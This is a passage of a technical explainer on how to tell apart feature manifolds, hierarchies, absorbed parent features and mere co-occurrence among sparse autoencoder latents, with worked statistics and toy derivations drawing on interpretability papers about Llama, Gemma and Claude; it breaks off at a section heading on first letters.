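# Telling manifolds, hierarchies, absorbed features and mere co-occurrence apart among sparse autoencoder latents

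## Sparse autoencoders and latents that fire together

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few parts, called latents, from a large stock. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as a programming language, a letter of the alphabet or the word "Monday". Interpretability researchers mostly study latents one at a time, but some latents repeatedly fire on the same words, and some go quiet exactly when another one fires. These patterns suggest that the latents are related but don't show how.

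### From activation vectors to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 4,096 entries, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A single entry rarely means much on its own.

Work on SAEs starts from a guess about what activation vectors consist of. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) breaks this guess into four assumptions. First, the network computes many features, which are properties of its input. Second, each feature has one direction in activation space. Third, the network represents the features by adding up their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Fourth, only a small share of all features is present on any one input. The last three assumptions together make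 up the linear representation hypothesis.

A 4,096-dimensional space can hold only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network that tolerates slight overlap can therefore represent far more features than it has neurons. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes this arrangement, which is usually called superposition. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are present at once, but it means that nobody can find the features by looking at neurons one at a time. SAEs are an attempt to solve this problem.

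A looser version of the hypothesis allows a feature more than one dimension. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write the activation vector as

$$x = \sum_i S_i f_i$$

where $S_i$ is a matrix whose columns span the subspace in which feature $i$ lives and $f_i$ holds the feature's coordinates in that subspace. If every feature has one dimension, this is the linear representation hypothesis again. If some have two or more, a feature can move along a curve as its value changes. An SAE's own parts are single directions in either case.

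The SAE has two halves. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $f$, with one number per latent, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent fires when its entry in $f$ is above zero, and it then adds its decoder direction, one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the reconstruction in proportion to that entry. The encoder weights determine when a latent fires, and training does not force them to match its decoder direction.

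The number of latents is the dictionary width. It usually exceeds the length of $x$ several times over: Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, train SAEs with 32,768 and 65,536 latents on the 4,096-entry vectors of Llama-3.1-8B. (They call latents "atoms" or "features", as many papers do. Here "feature" always means a property that the network itself represents.)

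With so many latents to hand, an accurate reconstruction is easy to get and proves little. The training loss therefore charges for the latents that the SAE uses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error, the second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The natural choice for $S(f)$ is the L0 norm, the number of latents that fire, but it changes in jumps, so it is hard to minimise by gradient descent. Many SAEs instead use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the activations, which falls smoothly as the activations shrink.

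The L1 penalty has a side effect that a small case makes plain. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 1 and one latent points exactly along it. The loss is then $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, and its minimum lies at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$, a little short of the right answer. (The decoder directions must keep a fixed length for this to make sense. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every activation, lengthen every direction to compensate, and escape the penalty.)

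A TopK SAE directly limits each token to at most $k$ active latents. Its encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. A variant called BatchTopK selects the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more active latents than others.

The "L0" of an SAE is the average number of latents active on one input. The SAE that Li and colleagues study most closely has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41, so roughly one latent in 400 fires on a given token. L0 depends heavily on how the researchers set $\lambda$ or $k$, and it doesn't measure how many features were present in the network. Researchers can compare L0 with the true number of active features only on artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that generates activation vectors from known features, has an average of 34 true features active per sample and tracks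 that figure alongside the SAE's L0.

Michaud and colleagues work out which features get a latent in the simplest case, where every feature is either absent or present at strength 1. Each time a feature occurs, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent and only $\lambda$ if it has one. A latent for a feature that occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens therefore lowers the average loss by $p(1-\lambda)$. The loss is lowest when an SAE with $N$ latents uses them for the $N$ most frequent features, and a wider SAE adds latents for rarer features without changing the existing ones.

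In practice, widening an SAE also changes the existing latents. In feature splitting, a wider SAE has several specific latents where a narrower one has a single general latent, such as "algebra" and "geometry" instead of "math". This happens often. In an SAE trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that begin with an uppercase "L", although a single "starts with L" latent would have worked just as well for some purposes.

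### Measuring the tie between two latents

Suppose an SAE has a latent A that fires on the names of days in general and a latent B that fires on "Monday". If we run the language model over a million tokens and record whether each latent fires on each token, every token falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | B fires | B silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
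| A fires | $m_{11}$ = 1,800 | $m_{10}$ = 8,200 | 10,000 |
| A silent | $m_{01}$ = 200 | $m_{00}$ = 989,800 | 990,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

All the usual pairwise firing statistics come from these four numbers. The plainest is the conditional firing probability, the share of one latent's firings on which the other fires too. It has two directions, and they can differ a great deal:

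$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{m_{11}}{m_{11}+m_{01}} = 0.90, \qquad P(B \mid A) = \frac{m_{11}}{m_{11}+m_{10}} = 0.18$$

The general latent fires nine in ten times that the "Monday" latent does, but "Monday" fires fewer than one in five times that the general latent does. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) computes the same ratio, but adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a latent never fires.

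A conditional probability takes no account of how often the other latent fires anyway. If A fired on 95% of all tokens, $P(A \mid B)$ would come out near 0.95 for almost any B, however unrelated. The phi coefficient corrects for this. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two on/off variables, and Li and colleagues use it to sort latents into groups. With $P(A)$ for the share of all tokens on which A fires and $P(A,B)$ for the share on which both fire, it reads

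$$\phi = \frac{P(A,B) - P(A)\,P(B)}{\sqrt{P(A)\,(1-P(A))\;P(B)\,(1-P(B))}}$$

The numerator measures how far joint firing exceeds what chance would give, and the denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. Phi is 0 when the latents fire independently and 1 when they always fire together, and swapping the two latents doesn't change it. For A and B, phi is only 0.40, although B rarely fires without A. Because A fires five times as often as B, phi would have reached only 0.45 if B had never fired without A.

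Phi is also a poor measure of negative association when latents fire rarely. Suppose the latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" each fire on 2,000 of the million tokens but never on the same one. If they fired independently, they would share about four tokens. Phi for this pair is −0.002, which is hard to tell from no relation, even though the two exclude each other completely.

Simpler scores can do worse. The simple matching coefficient, one of five measures that Li and colleagues try, is the share of tokens on which either both latents fire or neither does. Nearly all of that share comes from tokens on which neither fires, so the "Monday" and "Tuesday" latents score 0.996, while the closely tied A and B score only 0.992.

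Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the rate of joint firing with the rate to expect from independent latents, on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{PMI}(A,B) = \log_2 \frac{P(A,B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

A and B fire together 90 times as often as independence would predict, which gives a PMI of about 6.5 bits. PMI is minus infinity for a pair that never fires together, so it shows exclusion clearly where phi barely changes. However, PMI is biased towards rare events. Two latents that always fire together have a PMI of 6.6 bits if they fire on 10,000 tokens in a million, and 15.6 bits if they fire on 20, although 20 tokens are much weaker evidence.

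The counts depend partly on how firing is defined. *SynthSAEBench* counts any activation above zero, whereas Li and colleagues require an activation above 1. With BatchTopK, whether a latent fires on a token also depends on the other tokens in the batch. *MetaSAEs* (2026) therefore gives each latent a fixed threshold, calibrated on five million tokens so that the latent fires about as often as it did under the batch rule.

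The window used for counting matters even more. Here, two latents co-activate if they are active on the same token. Li and colleagues instead count two latents as co-occurring if both fire anywhere within the same block of 256 tokens, since they want to find latents that belong to the same kind of document. On that count, the "Monday" and "Tuesday" latents could co-occur often even though they never fire on the same token, because a text that mentions one day often mentions another.

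Decoder cosine similarity is a different sort of quantity. It is the cosine of the angle between two latents' decoder directions,

$$\cos(d_A, d_B) = \frac{d_A \cdot d_B}{\lVert d_A \rVert \, \lVert d_B \rVert}$$

and runs from 1 for the same direction through 0 for a right angle to −1 for opposite directions. It uses no firing data. Anyone with the SAE's weights can compute it without running the language model on a single token.

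Co-activation and decoder similarity are often correlated, but neither determines the other. Li and colleagues find that latents with more similar decoder directions tend to have higher phi coefficients, more so in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B than in layer 0. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds an SAE on matching pursuit, a procedure that picks latents one after another. It examines joint activity and decoder angles separately and points out that a dictionary can contain closely aligned latents without trouble as long as they do not co-activate. Conversely, two latents with decoder directions at right angles can fire on all the same tokens.

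### Four explanations for one group

Suppose these measures pick out a group of nine latents. Seven of them each fire on a different day of the week. An eighth fires on day names in general, but not on "Sunday". The ninth fires on tokens inside timetables. What does this group represent in the network?

The training loss penalizes latents for firing but has no term for how they relate to each other, so it doesn't help identify those relationships. Raw co-activation is also ambiguous. Bhalla and colleagues note that it mixes latents that jointly represent one structure with latents for concepts that merely tend to appear together in the data. They add that latents that fire almost everywhere obscure both.

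There are four possible explanations. First, the network may store the day as a position on a closed curve, a feature manifold that runs from Monday round to Sunday and back, with each day latent firing on its own stretch of the curve (the latents tile it). The seven latents then represent one variable, and the SAE introduces the borders between them. Second, the network may have a general feature, "day of the week", with "Monday" and the other six days as its children, each present only when the parent is. The general latent and the day latents then reflect two levels that exist in the network, and both the general latent and the "Monday" latent should fire on "Monday". Third, the network may have this hierarchy, but the SAE may obscure it through feature absorption. In that case, the "Sunday" latent's decoder direction has absorbed the parent's direction, and the general latent no longer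 fires on "Sunday". The general latent then looks like a day detector with an arbitrary exception, although the network's own general feature is still present on "Sunday". Fourth, some of the latents may represent separate features, such as "Monday" and "timetable", that occur on the same tokens because timetables contain days. This co-occurrence comes from the text and would weaken in a corpus without timetables.

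These explanations can all be true at once. The days could lie on a curve and also have a common parent, the SAE could absorb that parent only on Sundays, and the timetable latent could be in the group only because of the choice of documents. Two latents may also be related in more than one way. "Saturday" and "Sunday" can be neighbours on the curve, share a parent, and often appear together in writing about weekends.

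## The view that the latents cover a continuous manifold

On the first explanation, the latents for the seven days of the week together cover a single curve. An SAE needs several latents to represent the curve because it can only add up fixed directions.

Bhalla and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They argue that curved structures are common in language models, and that SAEs reconstruct them well but scatter them over many latents. They think this explains three familiar complaints about SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same data learn different latents because there are many equally good ways to cut up a curve. Pushing an activation vector along one latent's direction often works badly because the vector leaves the curve. And labels for single latents mislead because each latent covers only one stretch of a larger structure. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the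 study, gives an example in its plain-language account, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* One latent is labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and another has a label about extreme heat, but they fire at opposite ends of a single temperature scale.

### From Olah's notes to a traced computation

The idea goes back to Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarises his early suggestion that features may lie on a manifold, where neighbouring dictionary vectors have small angles between them and respond to similar data.

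Olah returned to the subject in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes. He separates two claims that had both been called "linear representation". One is that every feature has a single dimension, and the other is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He thinks the second matters far more, and it allows multidimensional features. Each point on a manifold then defines a ray from the origin, and the distance along the ray gives the feature's intensity. No ray is special, so infinitely many one-dimensional features could describe the same manifold.

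This makes it hard to tell a manifold from several one-dimensional features that just occur together. Olah suggests testing for continuity. If the network represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a single continuous feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), by Engels, Michaud and colleagues, reported circular representations of weekdays and months.

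A network could contain a curve without using it, so Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced a computation that uses one. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. They found ten latents that track this count, using a crosscoder (a relative of the SAE that works across several layers) with a dictionary of 10 million latents. Each of the ten fires on a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. For most counts, two of the ten are active.

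Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variance. A reconstruction from the ten latents alone follows this curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

The model uses this six-dimensional space to predict line breaks. When the researchers removed it from an early layer, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also took a prompt with 42 characters on its last line and, only within the six dimensions, replaced its vector with the average vector for other character counts. This changed whether the model broke the line.

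The strongest argument for treating the curve as one object comes from the next step of the computation. The model stores the width of the line on a second curve. Certain attention heads, the components that compare a token with earlier ones, rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is therefore strongest when the line is almost full. A rotation needs at least two dimensions. If the model stored the count and the width along straight lines, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing with no threshold at the end of the line.

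The ten latents can describe the same computation, apart from reconstruction error. Gurnee and colleagues say this description carries a "complexity tax" because it replaces one rotation with many interactions between pairs of latents, but they don't call it false. They also needed the latents to find the curve, because their first attempt, using only probes, failed.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports SAE latents with the same hill-shaped responses to line position in openly available models, and notes that automatic labels often miss these latents' role in counting. Goodfire describes a related case, an addition module in Llama-3.1-8B that works on circular representations of numbers. These cases are all favourable because anyone can compute the true character count or sum and order the activations by it. Gurnee and colleagues expect the approach to be much harder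 for concepts that nobody knows how to measure.

### When two latents are enough for a circle

Bhalla and colleagues start from a model of activation vectors that they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the manifold for concept $i$, $m_i$ is a point on it, and $f_i$ places that point in activation space. $S$ is the small set of concepts present on the token. They use this equation to state definitions and prove results, without claiming that networks obey it exactly.

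Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle. One number, the angle $\theta$, fixes the position, so the circle's intrinsic dimension is 1. Its points $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ span a plane, so its embedding dimension $k$ is 2.

A token can have a day and a month at once, and the sum of the two circles is a surface with a point for every combination of day and month. A dictionary made of typical points on that surface would need 84 of them to cover seven days and twelve months, whereas a dictionary of directions needs at most 19, because it can add a day to a month. Bhalla and colleagues prove that typical points of the combined surface generally don't lie near either circle, so the days can't be recovered by selecting a subset of those points. They therefore concentrate on SAEs whose latents are directions.

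An SAE captures a manifold, in their sense, if a fixed group $S^*$ of at most $k$ latents reconstructs every point on it:

$$\Big\lVert x_m - \sum_{i \in S^*} z_i(x_m)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x_m \in \mathcal{M}$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder direction and $\varepsilon$ is the error that we are willing to accept. For the circle, two latents would have to serve for the whole week. Neither would be a "Monday" latent. They would act as a pair of axes, and only their two values together would give the day.

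Their subspace recovery theorem gives conditions under which this happens. First, $k$ latents must exist whose decoder directions span exactly the manifold's subspace. Second, the SAE must reconstruct the manifold with an error of at most $\lambda$ (not the penalty weight this time). Third, the dictionary's coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its decoder directions, must satisfy

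$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

An idealised encoder then captures the manifold with an error proportional to $\lambda$. For a circle, the limit is 1/3, so any two directions must be at least about 70.5 degrees apart. For a manifold in six dimensions, such as the character count, the limit is 1/11, which raises the minimum angle to about 84.8 degrees.

The proof compares two ways of writing the same point, one using only the $k$ latents in the group and the other produced by the SAE. The two resulting vectors differ by at most $\lambda$. If the directions overlap little, activity outside the group is therefore at most a constant times $\lambda / (1-(2k-1)\mu)$, so deleting the outside latents changes the reconstruction only slightly. The bound grows without limit as $\mu$ approaches $1/(2k-1)$.

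The theorem gives only limited reassurance about real SAEs, because Bhalla and colleagues prove it for an encoder that runs orthogonal matching pursuit. That algorithm adds latents one at a time and refits all their activations after each addition, while a trained SAE has to choose its latents in a single pass. The proof also allows negative activations, which the SAEs in question can't produce because they use ReLU.

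That second difference matters for the circle because two non-negative activations can only reach the wedge between their latents' directions. If the directions are perpendicular, the wedge contains a quarter of a circle centred on the origin. Covering all of such a circle with latents in its plane takes at least three, for example at 120 degrees to one another. But any three directions in a plane include two with an absolute cosine of at least 1/2, which is over the limit of 1/3. Two latents can therefore cover the circle only if it lies far enough to one side of the origin to fit inside their wedge.

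### How extra latents break the circle up

The training loss does not limit a circle to two latents. Bhalla and colleagues point out that once a manifold has more latents than embedding dimensions, the SAE can tile it with latents that each cover one part, instead of reusing the same group everywhere. They compare this to place cells, neurons in an animal's brain that each fire in one part of a room.

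The sparsity penalty often favors tiling. To represent a point halfway between two perpendicular latents, each must fire at about 0.71, for a total L1 penalty of 1.41. A single latent aligned with that point would incur a penalty of 1. Under an L0 penalty, the first option counts as two active latents and the second as one. Tiling is less accurate, but the error falls quickly as latents are added. If seven evenly spaced latents cover the circle, with one active at a time at its best possible activation, they leave about 6% of the circle's variance unexplained. Twenty leave less than 1%. Whether the improvement is worth more latents depends on what else the SAE could do with them, a trade-off that Michaud and colleagues model.

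Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. One is shattering, in which the latents split the manifold into patches with little overlap. On the circle, the "Monday" latent stops firing about where the "Tuesday" latent starts, and only one or a few latents are active at any point. The number of latents depends on the manifold's size, not its embedding dimension.

In dilution, several latents fire at every point, and the active set changes gradually as the point moves. If twenty latents each respond to a quarter of the circle, for example, about five are active at a time. Wednesday then shares most of its active latents with late Tuesday and none with Sunday. Reconstructing the week takes more than two of the latents, but no single one is essential. The total number of latents can be ten times the embedding dimension or more.

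Bhalla and colleagues regard dilution as the worst case for interpretation, because some pairs of latents fire together and others don't. A researcher could look for two latents that always fire together under capture, or seven that consistently exclude one another under shattering, but dilution has neither pattern. The ten character-count latents are closer to shattering, since usually only two fire at once, although they overlap too much for a clean partition. In a synthetic benchmark with known manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues could move an SAE between the regimes by changing the number of latents allowed to fire on each input.

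### What the SAEs do in Llama-3.1-8B

To find out which regime occurs in practice, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. They compared five architectures: the L1, TopK and BatchTopK designs described above; JumpReLU, in which each latent has a learned threshold; and Matryoshka, in which nested subsets of the latents must also reconstruct the activation vector by themselves. They analysed only SAEs that explain more than 85% of the variance, and 16 of the 25 main SAEs they list meet this threshold.

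They then collected activations for nine variables: colour, temperature, age, geography, day, year, formality, sentence length and political bias. Most of the prompts are templates in which little changes except the variable. The 420 day prompts pair a weekday with a time, and the 199 year prompts consist of "The date is" and a year. They took the activation vector at the last token of each prompt. A few dimensions were enough to show smooth shapes, including a circle for the days and a helix for the years.

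Their main measurement, restricted $R^2$, asks how much of a manifold a small number of latents can reconstruct. It works as follows:

1. Run the activation vectors through the SAE and record the activation of every latent.
2. Pick the latent whose decoder direction explains the most variance in the manifold.
3. Subtract what that direction explains, and pick the next latent by what remains. Repeat until there are $n$ latents.
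4. Set all other latents to zero and decode.
5. Compare the result $\hat{m}_j$ with the true position $m_j$ of each point on the manifold:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \lVert m_j - \hat{m}_j \rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert m_j - \bar{m} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the average position. In artificial data, the true position is known. In Llama it isn't, so the method relies on prompts that vary mainly in one variable.

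If an SAE captures the days-of-the-week circle, $R^2$ is close to 1 with two latents. If seven latents are each active on a different seventh of the circle, any two of them reconstruct only two-sevenths of it, and $R^2$ is about 0.27. It reaches about 0.94 only with all seven.

In Llama, the variance explained, averaged over manifolds and architectures, keeps rising as latents are added and levels off only when the number of latents is well above the manifolds' embedding dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs don't capture manifolds compactly and place them in the dilution regime.

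The first half of that conclusion looks solid for these nine variables, but the second half is harder to infer from the curve. An average over manifolds and architectures can hide cases that behave differently. The selection rule may also make the group look bigger than it is. On a tiled circle, the first two directions explain nearly all the variance in the plane, so little is left to guide the third choice, although five arcs still have no latent. Most importantly for our question, a parent with seven children would also need more than two latents, and the times in the day prompts could bring in latents for hours. The analysis assumes that the manifold exists and measures how the SAE has divided it.

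Tuning curves, which plot a latent's activation against the value of the variable, give a more direct view. For the years, Bhalla and colleagues plotted the top ten latents of each SAE and found smooth, localised responses that overlap. Most of the SAEs have latents for the ones digit, which fire every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. Together they identify the year, much as a population of neurons can encode a position that no single neuron encodes.

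However, this may not be a tiling. A latent for years ending in 7 fires on 1977, 1987 and 1997, so it doesn't cover one stretch of the timeline. It could still cover one region of a helix that makes a full turn every ten years, because those years would lie above one another. But the tokenizer could also explain the pattern. Llama 3's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so "1987" becomes "198" and "7". The activations come from the last token, and a latent that only detects the token "7" would have the same periodic curve. The decade would come from the token before it. The decade and the final digit would then be two separate features that occur together in every written year.

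To map the latents' receptive fields, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space in which the days mostly lie, ran each through the SAE, and coloured it by the latent that fired most strongly. Each day got its own region, but TopK SAEs separated the regions by angle and L1 SAEs by straight boundaries. This fits the argument in *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) that every SAE design builds in assumptions about how a network arranges its concepts, and that these affect what the SAE can detect.

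The differing borders are good evidence that the SAE determines exactly where "Monday" ends, but weaker evidence that the network has no borders of its own. If the network stored seven separate clusters, different SAEs could still place the borders differently in the empty space between them. Colouring each point by its strongest latent always produces distinct regions, however much the latents overlap.

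Bhalla and colleagues respond to dilution by grouping latents after training, using an Ising model of which ones fire together. They call this a workaround and want methods that look for geometric objects from the start. Goodfire has since developed one such method, block-sparse featurizers, whose basic unit is a set of directions that tend to fire together.

### Splitting, absorption and trees

If SAEs tile manifolds, feature splitting needs no separate explanation. A wider SAE has more latents to cover the circle with, so each one covers a shorter piece of the same curve. A "weekend" latent may split into "Saturday" and "Sunday", and "Sunday" into "Sunday morning" and "Sunday evening", even though the network has no more features than before.

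The character-count latents support this only in part. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divide the count into very similar ranges, so adding latents didn't simply shorten the ranges. Latents did split along another variable. Of three that fire at roughly 20 to 45 characters, one fires at all line widths, one fires more on wide lines, and one fires more as the line's end approaches. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the start of the line, where the count is near zero, anchors the division. A circle has no such starting point, so the days might behave differently.

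Bhalla and colleagues also write that additive mixtures of manifolds, and SAEs that tile them, can partly explain feature absorption. They don't test this, but the day example suggests how it could work. The general day latent that skips "Sunday" might have a wide receptive field, from Monday to Saturday, next to a latent with a narrow one that covers Sunday. The gap would then be an ordinary border between two tiles, with no hidden parent.

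This view is most convincing where the values have a natural order, as days of the week do, since a time can fall between Tuesday and Wednesday. It is much less convincing for first letters, which Chanin and colleagues studied in their work on absorption, because a word's first letter can't be partway between "L" and "M".

A manifold, as Bhalla and colleagues use the word, can also be a hierarchy. They list nine variables and give each a shape, and the shape for geography is "hierarchical tree". The geography prompts contain a latitude and a longitude, which vary smoothly, and a request for the country, which belongs to a continent. They admit that "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", and that in practice they mean any curved, low-dimensional structure on which activations seem to lie. Their formal definition is stricter because it requires smooth manifolds, and a tree isn't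 smooth where it branches. A group of latents can therefore cover a manifold in the looser sense and still consist of a parent and its children.

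## The view that the latents form a hierarchy with absorbed parents

Either a border between two tiles or feature absorption could explain why the general day latent does not fire on "Sunday". Chanin and colleagues argue that absorption incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than an accurate representation wherever one feature implies another.

This view requires only that the child feature imply the parent feature. In the main example, the child is the word "short" and the parent is the property of starting with "S". This is a good test case because the implication has no exceptions and anyone can check the right answer.

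### Why the sparsity penalty produces absorption

In a simple example, a parent feature and a child feature have perpendicular unit directions $a_i$ and $a_j$, and each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. The parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always together with the parent. So 5% of inputs contain $a_i + a_j$, 20% contain $a_i$ alone, and 75% contain neither.

An SAE with two latents can reconstruct all of these inputs perfectly in two ways. In the accurate solution, the parent latent fires on 25% of inputs and the child latent on 5%, so the average L0 is 0.30. In the absorbed solution, the child latent's decoder points along $a_i + a_j$, and the parent latent stops firing when the child is present. The parent latent then fires on only 20% of inputs, which lowers the average L0 to 0.25.

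Absorption also lowers the L1 penalty. In the accurate solution, the penalty for an input with the child is 1 + 1 = 2. In the absorbed solution, a single latent has to produce a vector of length $\sqrt{2}$. If decoder directions have length 1, its activation is about 1.41, and so is the penalty. The average penalty over all inputs falls from 0.30 to about 0.27, and the reconstruction error is zero in both solutions.

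The absorbed solution requires the parent latent's encoder and decoder directions to differ. The encoder computes the dot product of the input with $a_i - a_j$, which is 1 for the parent alone and 0 for parent and child together. The decoder direction is still exactly $a_i$, so a researcher who looked only at the decoder would see a perfect match with the network's feature and miss that the latent doesn't fire when the child is present.

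Chanin and colleagues also prove that training can move gradually from one solution to the other. They let the child latent take over a share $\delta$ of the parent's direction and show that reconstruction stays perfect for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, while the penalty on a child input falls steadily from 2 to $2-\delta$. Their proof lets the child's decoder vector grow longer than 1. If decoder lengths are fixed at 1, the penalty is $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which also falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41. Gradient descent on an L1 penalty therefore has a downhill path into absorption. L0 changes only when $\delta$ reaches 1, because both latents stay active until then.

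Chanin and colleagues confirmed the result in a small experiment. They built 50-dimensional vectors from four perpendicular features, one present on 25% of inputs and three on 5%, and trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of them. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature. When one of the rarer features (the child) could occur only with the common one (the parent), the child's latent absorbed the parent's direction, and the other two latents were unaffected. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post on the same experiments, gives an example in which the input contains both parent and child but only one latent fires, with an activation of 1.42.

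A TopK SAE has no penalty to reduce, but absorption frees one of its $k$ places for something else. Chanin and colleagues tested this with a BatchTopK SAE and 12 features, setting $k$ to 2. The parent was present on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and the other ten features on 15% each. That makes 2.14 features per input on average, slightly more than the SAE could use. With the parent absorbed, 1.9 latents are enough, and the trained SAE did absorb it. (Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different outcome, the collapse of several children into one shared direction, and derive the penalty above which that is cheaper.)

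When a child absorbs the parent, the sparsity loss falls in proportion to how often the child occurs. A child can absorb the parent only if it has its own latent, and a wider SAE has latents for more children. A stronger sparsity penalty makes each reduction in loss larger. The derivation therefore predicts more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs.

This view doesn't predict which children will absorb the parent. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty for every child that has its own latent, so the penalty alone can't explain why the general day latent would skip Sunday but still fire on Monday. If all seven days absorbed the parent, and the parent never occurred without one of them, the general latent would never fire. Only the specific latents would remain active, which is feature splitting.

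### How much of the parent moves

An identity shows what the accurate and absorbed solutions have in common. If the parent has activation $z_i$ and the child $z_j$, then for any number $\lambda$ (here not the penalty weight)

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i)$$

The right-hand side is the same vector written with a different parent activation and a different child direction, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose between the two descriptions. The table shows the identity for an input on which both features have strength 1, with decoder directions rescaled to length 1.

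| $\lambda$ | Parent latent | Child latent | L1 cost | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 3.41 | 2 |
| 0 (accurate) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 2 |
| −1 (full absorption) | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

An L1 penalty favours lower values of $\lambda$ until the parent latent reaches zero. In the notation of Chanin and colleagues, $\lambda$ is $-\delta$.

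*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) states the same identity but allows only $\lambda \ge 0$. Latent activations can't be negative, so $z_i + \lambda z_j$ must be at least zero on every input. Chanin and colleagues assume that parent and child are equally strong, so $\lambda$ can be as low as −1. Peng and colleagues allow the child to be stronger than the parent. If it can be up to twice as strong, $\lambda$ can't go below −0.5, and if there is no limit to how much stronger it can be, $\lambda$ can't be negative.

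With $\lambda \ge 0$, the parent latent fires without gaps, on exactly the inputs where the parent is present, though the directions remain ambiguous. Peng and colleagues therefore expect a sufficiently wide SAE with well-chosen sparsity to recover parents and children together, including parents that narrower SAEs lost.

Their restriction rules out absorption with perfect reconstruction, but a real SAE can make small errors. Chanin and colleagues tested this by letting the parent's strength vary slightly around 1 while the child's stayed at 1. When both had strength 1, the child latent fired at 1.27 and the parent latent at 0.22. When the parent's strength was 0.90, its latent fired at 0.12, and at 0.75 it did not fire.

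These numbers fit the identity with $\lambda \approx -0.78$. A child direction of $a_j + 0.78\,a_i$ has length 1.27, and the parent latent has to supply the remaining $z_i - 0.78$. This is 0.22 in the first case, 0.12 in the second, and slightly negative in the third, where the ReLU sets it to zero. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. The child latent can add the two directions only in a fixed proportion, so the parent latent supplies the rest when the parent feature is stronger than that proportion allows. Here the two latents still fire together on most inputs that contain the child feature, and only the strength of the parent latent's activation is misleading.

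The implication can also have exceptions. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* includes another experiment in which the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. Under a weak penalty, the parent latent still fired when both were present, but at about 0.6 instead of 1. When the penalty was four times as strong, the parent latent stopped firing in those cases. Under this stronger penalty, the child latent fired at 0.70 when the child occurred alone. Because its decoder direction was a roughly equal mix of the two features, the reconstruction included the parent at half strength even though the parent was absent.

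### First letters in language models

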